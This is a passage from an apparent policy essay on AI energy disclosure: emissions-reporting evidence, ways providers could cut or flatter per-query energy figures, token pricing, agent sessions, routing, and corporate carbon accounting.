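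This distinction matters for the EU's AI Act, which keeps providers' energy figures confidential. If AI companies behave like American factories, reporting these figures confidentially will, on its own, do little to change their behaviour.

Tomar's study is also the best evidence that disclosure can work without pressure from customers. Tomar found no strong sign of pressure from customers, investors or the general public. Managers seem to have compared their sites with similar ones, since sites that emitted more than their peers for the same activity later made larger cuts. The cuts were also larger where the state's senators favoured climate action, which suggests that companies feared future laws.

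The main objection is that companies moved emissions instead of cutting them. NBER's *Emissions Disclosure Requirements Lower CO₂ Output* (2021) summarises a study of the same programme by Lavender Yang, Nicholas Muller and Pierre Liang, which found that emissions fell by more than 7% at power plants that had to disclose them but rose by at least 25% at some small plants that were exempt. In another version of the study, the improvement disappeared when the researchers looked at whole companies. Bauckloh, Klein and colleagues found that companies covered by the programme reduced their emissions relative to the size of their business, but not in total.

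Tomar reports that the sites did not achieve their cuts simply by reducing production or moving it abroad, but they could have shifted it to exempt plants within the United States. Together, these studies make it likely that publication changed what happened at the covered sites, but much less certain that it lowered the total.

### What an AI provider could change

An AI provider has more ways to lower its figure than a restaurant has to lighten a burger, and users would not notice some of them:

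| Change | How it saves energy | Who would notice |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller default model | Fewer calculations for each token | People with difficult questions |
| More routing to small models | Large models handle only the queries that seem to need them | People whose difficult query goes to a small model |
| Larger batches | More answers share each reading of the model from memory | People who have to wait longer |
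| Caching | The server reuses earlier work, such as a long document it has already processed | Hardly anyone, unless a stored answer is out of date |
| Lower numerical precision | The server stores and processes the model's numbers with fewer digits | Hardly anyone, unless errors increase |
| Shorter answers | Fewer tokens to write | Everyone, though some would be pleased |

Providers could save the most energy by changing the default model or how they route queries. If a provider that used a 0.3 Wh model for every query switched 80% of them to a 0.08 Wh model, its average would fall by almost 60%, to about 0.12 Wh per query. Some of that saving would be lost if people disliked the smaller model's answers and asked again.

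The way a server handles requests can matter even more. In *Understanding Efficiency*, Delavande, Pierrard and Luccioni (2026) measured a small open model that used 0.12 Wh per request when it handled requests one at a time. Software that batched the requests cut this to 0.0096 Wh. Sending them at regular half-second intervals, which made the batches more consistent, lowered it to 0.0011 Wh, about a hundredth of the original. Commercial providers already batch requests, so a disclosure rule could not produce another hundredfold saving. The result is more relevant to organisations that run their own models on poorly configured servers.

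Lowering numerical precision saves energy less reliably. In the same tests, it cut the energy for processing a long prompt by up to a factor of four in larger models. But an 8-bit format often used two to three times as much energy as full precision when generating the answer, because the software spent extra time converting the compressed numbers back. Other software might do better. A law that prescribed particular techniques could therefore increase energy use. Requiring a measured result would leave engineers to find out what works.

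With several of these changes, a provider can often cut energy use without making the answer noticeably worse, so energy resembles trans fat more than calories. But trans fat was a convenient ingredient that manufacturers had little reason to replace before labels and health warnings, while an AI provider already pays for every watt-hour it wastes.

### Efficiency without a mandate

The energy used by Google's median prompt fell 33-fold without a law requiring it. In *How much energy does Google's AI use?*, Vahdat and Dean (2025) credit several methods, including models that activate only the parts a query needs and small models trained on the output of large ones. Google also uses speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several words and a large model checks them together, and it moves models between machines as demand changes so fewer chips sit idle.

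Lower electricity bills are only part of the reason for providers to answer queries more efficiently. As an invented example, suppose an AI chip costs $2 an hour over its working life and draws 1 kW, including its share of the server and cooling. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, electricity adds 10 cents an hour. If an engineer doubles the number of queries the chip answers per hour, both costs per query halve, and the company saves 20 times as much on chips as on electricity. At prices like these, a company short of chips would work hard on efficiency even if electricity were free.

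The effect of a disclosure rule would be hard to detect because energy use per prompt is already falling so quickly. If Google's 33-fold fall in energy per median prompt had been spread evenly over the year, each 8% drop would have taken about nine days. A rule that achieved the same 8% cut as the British emissions law would therefore have brought Google's progress forward by little more than a week, too small a change to show up in a comparison of its figures before and after the rule. There would also be few efficient techniques left for the rule to encourage.

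Disclosure could have more effect where using extra energy attracts customers. A provider might keep batches small to answer faster, turn on reasoning by default because it does better in quality comparisons, or add AI summaries that users didn't request to pages. In each case, the provider has decided that the benefit is worth the cost of the chips. A published figure would add a risk to its reputation, which could change a close decision.

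Turning reasoning on by default is probably the clearest example. If one provider did this and its rival did not, the first would publish a typical figure about 13 times as high, according to simulations by Oviedo and colleagues. It would have to explain the difference to journalists and legislators, or use a router to reserve reasoning for difficult questions. But if its answers were clearly better, it might accept the bad publicity.

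Companies could also learn from each other's figures, as American factories seem to have done. An engineering team that uses twice as much energy as a rival on a standard answer would know that a large saving is possible. The EPA's data often showed emissions for each boiler or furnace, so factory managers could see where their rivals did better. But a single watt-hour figure would give the engineering team little idea whether its rival had better chips, larger batches or a smaller model.

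### Making a figure look good

A company under pressure to publish a low figure can change how it calculates the figure instead of reducing the product's energy use. It can report a median, which a few very demanding queries hardly affect. Even an average can mislead if the company decides what counts as a query. Suppose a chatbot uses 0.3 Wh per answer, and its provider adds an automatic suggestion after each one that uses 0.02 Wh. If each suggestion counts as a separate query, the average falls from 0.3 to 0.16 Wh, although total energy use rises by about 7%.

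Splitting answers has a similar effect. A chatbot could write 300 tokens instead of 600 and then ask whether the user wants more, which would cut the figure for each answer by about half. Users who say yes would cause at least as much energy use as before, because the server must also process the second request. Publishing either energy per thousand tokens or a yearly total alongside energy per query would expose both tricks.

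A provider can lower the figure even more by choosing a narrow system boundary, which counts less of the energy used. Vahdat and Dean say that Google's own narrow figure, 0.10 Wh compared with 0.24 Wh under a broader boundary, "substantially underestimates the real operational footprint". If a rival used the same amount of energy but published only the narrow figure, Google would look 2.4 times worse because it had counted more. A disclosure law would therefore penalise the companies that report most fully unless it set one boundary for everyone.

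Leaving out the most energy-intensive products can hide most of a provider's energy use. Google's figure covers only text prompts in one app, so it excludes video generation. At a hypothetical service, 99 of every 100 requests are ordinary chats that use 0.3 Wh each, and the other is an agent task that uses 150 Wh, about what Hausfather's coding prompts averaged. The 99 chats use about 30 Wh in total, so a published figure for chats alone would cover 99% of the provider's requests but only 17% of its energy use.

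Another risk, suggested by the American power plants, is that a company might move demanding features from chat into agents if a law covered only chat. Its chat figure would improve even though the same work continued in agents. Requiring a separate figure for every kind of task would prevent this better than requiring one overall figure.

A provider can also lower its published carbon figure by buying certificates showing that a wind or solar farm produced a certain amount of electricity, then deducting the corresponding emissions from its accounts. Its data centre may still draw power from a gas plant on a windless night. If generating the local electricity emits 345 g of CO2 per kilowatt-hour, an answer that uses 0.3 Wh causes about 0.1 g of emissions. With enough certificates, the provider could report zero without changing its model, its chips or the energy each answer uses.

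Buying clean energy can still be worthwhile, especially if it leads to new wind and solar farms. Google also has a stricter goal of running on carbon-free energy around the clock. But a user comparing two models would learn more from watt-hours than from a carbon figure. A law that also requires a carbon figure could require two versions, one that counts clean-energy certificates and one that excludes them.

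### Trade secrets and the cost of compliance

A provider might worry that rivals could work out the size of its model from the energy it uses, but one energy figure reveals little about size unless rivals also know how the provider runs its servers. A rival could run Epoch AI's calculation backwards and infer from a disclosed 0.29 Wh that the model uses 100 billion parameters for each token. If the chips ran at half the speed Epoch AI assumed, the same energy would imply 50 billion parameters, and at twice the speed it would imply 200 billion.

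Comparisons within one company reveal more than comparisons between companies. If two models run on the same chips in similar batches and one uses a quarter of the energy per token, it probably does about a quarter of the calculations. Rivals could also infer from a sudden drop in a model's figure that the provider had installed new chips or replaced the model. Prices and response speeds already give similar hints, though a company can set a price for reasons unrelated to computation.

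Providers risk revealing the most to rivals if every answer shows its exact energy, because a rival could compare thousands of answers. Calculating the figure from published monthly averages would remove most of this risk. If the provider uses one published rate for reading a token and another for writing one, a rival learns nothing beyond those rates, however many questions it asks.

Routing would still be visible, because the rate shows which model answered. But users have a reasonable interest in knowing when a smaller model has answered them, so a government might decide that routing is not worth keeping secret.

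Classes or ranges would hide more detail. If each class covered a doubling of energy, such as 0.2 to 0.4 Wh, neither rivals nor users could tell 0.22 from 0.38 Wh, so a saving of more than 40% might not show. A switch from 0.3 to 0.08 Wh would still show because it crosses at least one class boundary. Classes would therefore be more useful for choosing between a large and a small model than for showing small savings, such as those from a shorter answer. They would also give providers thresholds to aim for, with the advantages and drawbacks seen in Chile.

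In a confidential audit, the provider would show its meter readings, server records and model sizes to an auditor who must keep them secret, and would publish only the figure the auditor had checked. Companies would prefer to keep the figure confidential too, but in Tomar's study, reporting only to the regulator had no detectable effect.

Regulators can check figures without an outside auditor. American factories certify their own emissions reports, and the EPA checks them electronically and questions anything odd. The agency could fine companies up to $37,500 for each day of a violation, although Tomar notes that it had never done so. This approach would also be cheaper than outside audits for AI, but software is less likely to catch a wrong figure if it looks plausible.

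Cost is a weaker objection for large providers, which already count tokens for billing and know how much electricity their data centres use. It is more serious for a small company that rents chips by the hour and has no access to the electricity meters. The EPA handled a similar problem by setting several levels of accuracy. The largest furnaces and boilers need continuous monitors, at a fixed cost of $25,000 to $75,000 each, while small ones can estimate their emissions from the fuel they burn and a standard conversion factor. An AI law could likewise require the largest providers to base their figures on metered energy and let small ones multiply their token counts by standard rates for the models they use. Those rates should be set slightly high, so that companies with efficient servers have a reason to measure.

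## Business customers, token prices and agents

Companies that connect their own software to AI models through an API already receive a token count with every answer, which determines their bill. Adding an energy figure could change what a company does only if saving energy required different choices from saving money, or if the company had a reason besides money to care about energy.

### Metered access and flat subscriptions

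Anthropic, OpenAI and Google charge developers a price per token, with no subscription fees or volume discounts, according to the Toulouse School of Economics paper *How should AI be priced?* A developer who halves the number of tokens halves the bill. Subscriptions cost a fixed amount each month and usually include a usage allowance, so a subscriber below the limit saves nothing by using less.

The same usage can cost far more at metered rates than on a flat subscription. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) calculated that his monthly use of AI tools would cost about $1,000 at Anthropic and another $1,000 at OpenAI at metered rates, but he paid each company a flat $100. Large companies such as Uber can no longer buy those flat plans. A subscriber would therefore learn more from an energy figure than a large company would, since the company already sees a cost for every query.

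### Electricity, tokens and working time

Electricity is a tiny part of what a business spends on an AI answer. The table compares a 0.3 Wh query with a 0.6 kWh coding-agent session, using the prices that *Agent-as-a-Router* (2026) lists for Claude Opus 4.6: $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens. The query has 500 input tokens and 500 output tokens. The session has ten million tokens, nearly all of them text that the agent rereads, which is billed at a tenth of the input price.

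| | 0.3 Wh query | 0.6 kWh agent session |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity at 10 cents per kWh | 0.003 cents | 6 cents |
| Tokens | 1.5 cents | about $7.60 |
| Working time at $60 an hour | $1 for one minute | $30 for half an hour |

The tokens cost about 500 times as much as the electricity for the query, and nearly 130 times as much for the agent session. The working times are invented, but the conclusion hardly depends on them. If an employee spent four seconds working out how to avoid using any electricity in the session, that time would cost more than the electricity saved.

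Neuralwatt, a small company that sells access to AI models and software for managing their power use, charges by energy, at a flat $5 per kWh, according to a press release carried by Utility Dive (2026). That is 50 times the electricity price in the table, because it also has to pay for the chips. The session would cost $3 at that rate. Under this pricing, a customer who cuts energy use by a fifth also cuts the bill by a fifth, which a disclosure rule alone could not achieve.

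### How closely prices follow energy

Token prices are a fair but imperfect guide to energy use. The cheaper model used more energy in only about one in five of the Sustainable AI Group's comparisons, so a company that buys the cheaper model usually gets the more efficient one.

Prices also differ more between models than energy use does. *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (2026) uses an invented price list in which the top tier costs 25 times as much per token as the cheapest. The prices are within the range that companies charged in September 2026. The Sustainable AI Group says companies' larger models use nearly four times as much energy as their smaller ones. The comparisons cover different models, but they suggest that price already gives customers who pay per token a stronger reason to choose a small model than an energy figure would.

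Many estimates of energy cannot test this link because they assume it. *WFDB-x* (2026) describes a software package that a research team built in October 2026 with Claude Opus 5.5, which took 18,655 model calls over 15 days. To estimate the energy, the team used Simon Couch's rates:

- 390 Wh per million tokens of new input
- 39 Wh per million tokens that the model reads again from its *cache*, a store of text it has already processed
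- 1,950 Wh per million tokens of output

Couch took the ratios between these rates from Anthropic's prices. At $5, $0.50 and $25 per million tokens, each dollar spent corresponds to exactly 78 Wh, whatever the model did. A company that used these rates would learn nothing about its energy use beyond what its bill already showed.

### The energy of an agent session

Zeke Hausfather analysed his own Claude Code logs for The Climate Brink and put the median session at 0.6 kWh, with a range of 0.25 to 1.2 kWh. A typical session involved more than a hundred model calls and about ten million tokens. He used 3.0 kWh on an average day, more than two refrigerators use, and 11 kWh on the heaviest day.

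Hausfather knew how many tokens he had used but had to estimate the energy per token. Over the eight weeks, about 96% of the tokens were cache reads, because the agent goes back over everything it has read and written so far at each step. Only 0.4% were output. Applying those shares and Couch's rates to a session of ten million tokens gives:

**energy = 0.36 × 390 + 0.04 × 1,950 + 9.6 × 39 ≈ 590 Wh**

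The first number in each product is in millions of tokens. Cache reads account for almost two-thirds of the total, and their rate is the least certain. Hausfather assumed that reading a token from the cache takes 10% as much energy as processing a new one, because Anthropic charges 10% as much. The session uses about 260 Wh if the true share is 1% and about 1,150 Wh if it is 25%. This assumption accounts for nearly all of his range. He also tried three published methods on the full eight weeks, but two of them also rely on prices.

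Even counting the tokens was difficult. The log repeats each answer's token count on several lines, so adding up every line would have given 2.2 times the true number. Claude, which helped with the analysis, also counted duplicate files at first, which doubled the total. Hausfather noticed only because the result seemed too high.

Other estimates vary widely. Couch's median session used 41 Wh, with 24 model calls and 592,000 tokens. Energy per token was similar in Hausfather's sessions, which used more energy because they were much larger. Andy Masley's calculator gives 459 Wh for a session of 100,000 tokens. That total looks close to Hausfather's, but the energy per token is about 75 times as high, perhaps because Masley's count leaves out cache reads. Bahi's central value is 321 Wh, halfway between Couch's median and Hausfather's. The database has no other source for agents.

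*Re-Reading Is Not Free* (2026) concludes that researchers still know little about how real coding work divides between cached reading, new input and output. Providers could remove much of the uncertainty by publishing an energy rate for each, but Anthropic has published none.

### Who uses inference

No large AI company seems to publish how much of its electricity goes to consumer chats, business software and agents. A rough calculation suggests that short chats use only a small share. Bahi cites a forecast that servers designed for AI will use 31% of data centres' 565 TWh in 2026, or about 175 TWh. The estimate of 0.4 TWh a year for ChatGPT's queries is about 0.2% of that. Even if the average query used ten times as much as OpenAI stated, the share would be little more than 2%. But the remainder includes training, video, other companies' chatbots and idle machines as well as agents, so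 the calculation doesn't show how much agents use.

The best data on what developers do come from OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes queries to hundreds of models. In *State of AI* (2025), Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues examined 100 trillion tokens and found that agentic use was rising. More recent data in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) show that programming accounts for half of the tokens that OpenRouter classifies, and technology for another fifth.

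These shares do not describe AI use as a whole. OpenRouter handles just under 1% of the market, according to Nagle and Yue (2025), and its data doesn't cover people who use the ChatGPT or Gemini apps. Half of the tokens also doesn't mean half of the energy, because many of the tokens agents use are cached and take less energy to process. Anthropic's own figures suggest a similar pattern for business use, though. Hausfather reports that 97% of the company's API use follows patterns in which the model mostly works by itself.

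In Garland and Heneghan's model of a university, by contrast, ordinary conversation accounts for about 87% of the electricity used for AI today and agents for about 8%. In their 2030 scenario, agents account for 78% and conversation for 20%. The scenario depends on assumptions about how quickly staff and students adopt agents, and is not a forecast. Together, these sources suggest that agents already dominate developers' use and could dominate elsewhere. If they do, a display aimed at chatbot users could influence only a shrinking share of the energy.

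### Queries that no person reads

Each of Hausfather's prompts led to about 12 model calls. Even if the provider had attached an energy figure to every call, he would have seen no figure unless Claude Code had added them up and shown him the total. Many business systems run without a user present. A program that sorts a company's invoices overnight will not use an energy figure unless its developers have programmed it to.

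For such software, the figure has to be a machine-readable field. Neuralwatt already provides one. Since June 2026 it has returned each request's carbon emissions along with its energy use, using live data on the local electricity grid, according to Neuralwatt (2026). The company says its volume has doubled every month, but it has not shown that customers used less energy because of the field.

A developer could use the field to set an agent a limit of, say, 500 Wh for a task. The agent would add up the figures and ask for permission before going further. It could also give routine steps, such as searching files, to a smaller model and check whether the total fell, or stop when a task was going badly. *AgentStop* (2026) tests early stopping with agents that run on people's own computers. A coding task could take 50 to 60 model calls, and the first ten steps used most of the energy (the paper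 gives both 60% and 80%), so a program has to recognise a failing attempt early to save much. AgentStop looks for signs of low confidence in the model's word choices, so it needs energy measurements to decide when stopping is worthwhile, but not a new figure after every call.

The same is true of many other uses. If a provider calculates each figure from monthly averages, the figure is only the token counts multiplied by fixed rates. Developers already receive the token counts, so they could do the multiplication themselves if the rates for each model were public. A field for each answer would add information only if it reflected changing conditions, such as how busy the servers are, or showed which model the provider had routed the query to.

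### Tests of energy-aware routing

A company can also run its own router. Siddiqui, Rojas and colleagues (2026), in *Measured Joules, Learned Routes*, trained one on measured energy. They gave the same questions to nine open models and recorded which answers were right and how much energy the chips used. Such measurements can help a router avoid using more energy than a question needs. On one arithmetic question, the smallest model and a reasoning model both answered correctly, using 82 and 2,864 joules respectively, while a mid-sized model used 638 joules and got it wrong.

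They then trained a small language model to choose among the nine. It lost points for picking a model that answered wrongly, and earned more for a correct answer if the chosen model used little energy. On new questions, it was about as accurate as UniRoute, an existing router, but used 23% less energy per answer, 1,692 joules (0.47 Wh) instead of 2,192 (0.61 Wh).

This is evidence that software can save energy when it has the data, but the saving in practice is uncertain. The collection had only 472 questions, and the energy figures leave out the router's own consumption and the chips' idle power. The researchers also had measurements for every model on every training question, which a customer of OpenAI or Anthropic couldn't get from a disclosed average. *GreenServ* (2026) describes a similar router that weighs accuracy against measured energy, but learns while it handles requests.

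Companies already have a financial reason to route requests to cheaper models. Suppose a router can send 70% of requests to the cheapest tier in the invented price list. With equal numbers of input and output tokens, the bill falls by about 67%. If the small model uses a quarter as much energy, energy use falls by about 52% without anyone looking at an energy figure. Disclosure would change the router's choice mainly when two models cost about the same but differ in energy use, or when the more efficient one costs slightly more and the company is willing to pay the difference.

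### Token budgets and the response to price

Companies cut back on AI in 2026 because of the bills. Quartz (2026) reported that Uber spent its annual AI budget in four months, then limited each employee to $1,500 a month for each tool. Willison points out that an engineer who reached the limit on two tools would spend $36,000 a year, about 11% of the median pay package of Uber's American software engineers. At Couch's rates, $1,500 of tokens represents about 117 kWh, or $12 of electricity, which seems too small a sum to prompt a new policy.

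The Next Web's *The tokenmaxxing era is over. Now companies are ‘tokenminimizing’* reports that AT&T and Meta were also restricting use, and that agents had tripled companies' AI bills while prices per token fell. *TokenBudgeting* (Huang, Brookhart and Patel, 2026), based on conversations with more than 50 business customers, concludes that budgets had become normal but that the stories about Uber and Meta were overstated and reflected poor incentives at those companies.

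Some companies previously ranked employees on leaderboards by how many tokens they used, and employees competed to use more. Displaying usage can therefore increase it if managers treat high usage as a sign of effort. Employees would be less likely to boast about energy use, but a company that displayed an energy figure beside each employee's output would have to make clear whether it wanted them to use more or less.

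Studies disagree about how strongly customers respond to price. In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) estimate a short-run *price elasticity* just above one, meaning that a 1% price cut raises use by slightly more than 1%. They call the estimate preliminary. Aubakirova and colleagues, who work for OpenRouter and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, find much weaker responses overall and note that the price of tokens is small compared with the cost of a developer's time. Some of the difference might come from customers switching between models when a price changes.

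Even with the stronger response, electricity costs would have little effect on use. At Couch's rates, electricity is about 0.8% of the token price. If its cost doubled and providers passed on the whole increase, prices would rise by about 0.8% and use would fall by about the same percentage. Disclosing an energy figure would have a larger effect only if companies cared about energy far beyond what it costs.

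### Information and a price at Yale

Some organisations put their own price on emissions. In *Nature* in 2017, Kenneth Gillingham, Stefano Carattini and Daniel Esty described a trial at Yale University that compared such a price with information alone. Yale randomly assigned 20 campus buildings to four schemes for six months from December 2015. In one, managers received reports on their building's energy use and emissions but paid nothing. In the other three, a charge of $40 per tonne of CO2 affected the building's budget, and each scheme had different rules for returning the money. Buildings that faced the charge used less energy than those that did not.

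The trial had only about five buildings in each scheme, so it can't measure the effect of information precisely, but it suggests that a report has more influence when money depends on it. Yale then extended a $40 charge to 259 buildings, according to the Yale Daily News. The university returns what it collects, so buildings that do better than the rest gain money overall.

The same charge would hardly affect AI use. At Couch's rates, a dollar of tokens uses 78 Wh, which causes about 27 g of CO2 on a grid that emits 345 g per kilowatt-hour. A charge of $40 per tonne would add about a tenth of a cent. A building manager can lower a large energy bill by changing when the heating runs, whereas a software team would see its costs rise by 0.1%. The charge would have to be about a hundred times as high to raise them by 10%.

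### Procurement and carbon accounts

Business customers may have more use for energy data when they choose a supplier or report their emissions than when they send a query. Companies that report emissions usually count the AI services they buy under *Scope 3*, which covers emissions from suppliers and other activities outside the company's direct control. The GHG Protocol, the main accounting standard, gives preference to data from the supplier. Without such data, a company may multiply its spending by the industry's average emissions per dollar. Its reported emissions then fall if it negotiates a discount, but not if it moves to an equally expensive model that uses half the energy.

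Suppliers provide only some of the data. Garland and Heneghan report that Google Cloud gives customers an emissions figure for their account, including the Gemini API, but no figure per user or query. Microsoft's emissions dashboard for its office software leaves out Copilot, the AI assistant built into that software. The Sustainable AI Group developed its estimates partly with companies that wanted to fill such gaps, including the online marketplace Etsy.

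Garland and Heneghan advise institutions to ask for energy data per query or per user in their contracts. They also want figures for how many model calls each kind of request produces and the mean energy of those calls. A university or government department could refuse to buy from a supplier that won't provide this data, which an individual chatbot user cannot do effectively. But this is still only a recommendation, and there doesn't seem to be a published case of a large customer changing its AI supplier because of an energy figure.

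The location of the data centre may affect a customer's carbon accounts more than the choice of model. In Garland and Heneghan's comparison, generating the same amount of electricity emits about 30 times as much CO2 with a mix of coal and gas as with low-carbon sources. A figure in watt-hours doesn't show this difference, so a buyer with a carbon target would also need to know where the supplier runs its models.

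For now, AI is a very small part of these accounts. Garland and Heneghan compared their model with the reported Scope 3 emissions of 21 Australian universities and found that AI inference typically added about 0.1%. In their 2030 scenario the median was about 1%, and the share was higher at eight of the universities. An organisation has little reason to manage 0.1% of its emissions closely, but at several per cent its auditors might start asking where the number comes from. The organisation could answer them with an annual total from its AI provider, broken down by model, and wouldn't need a figure for every query.
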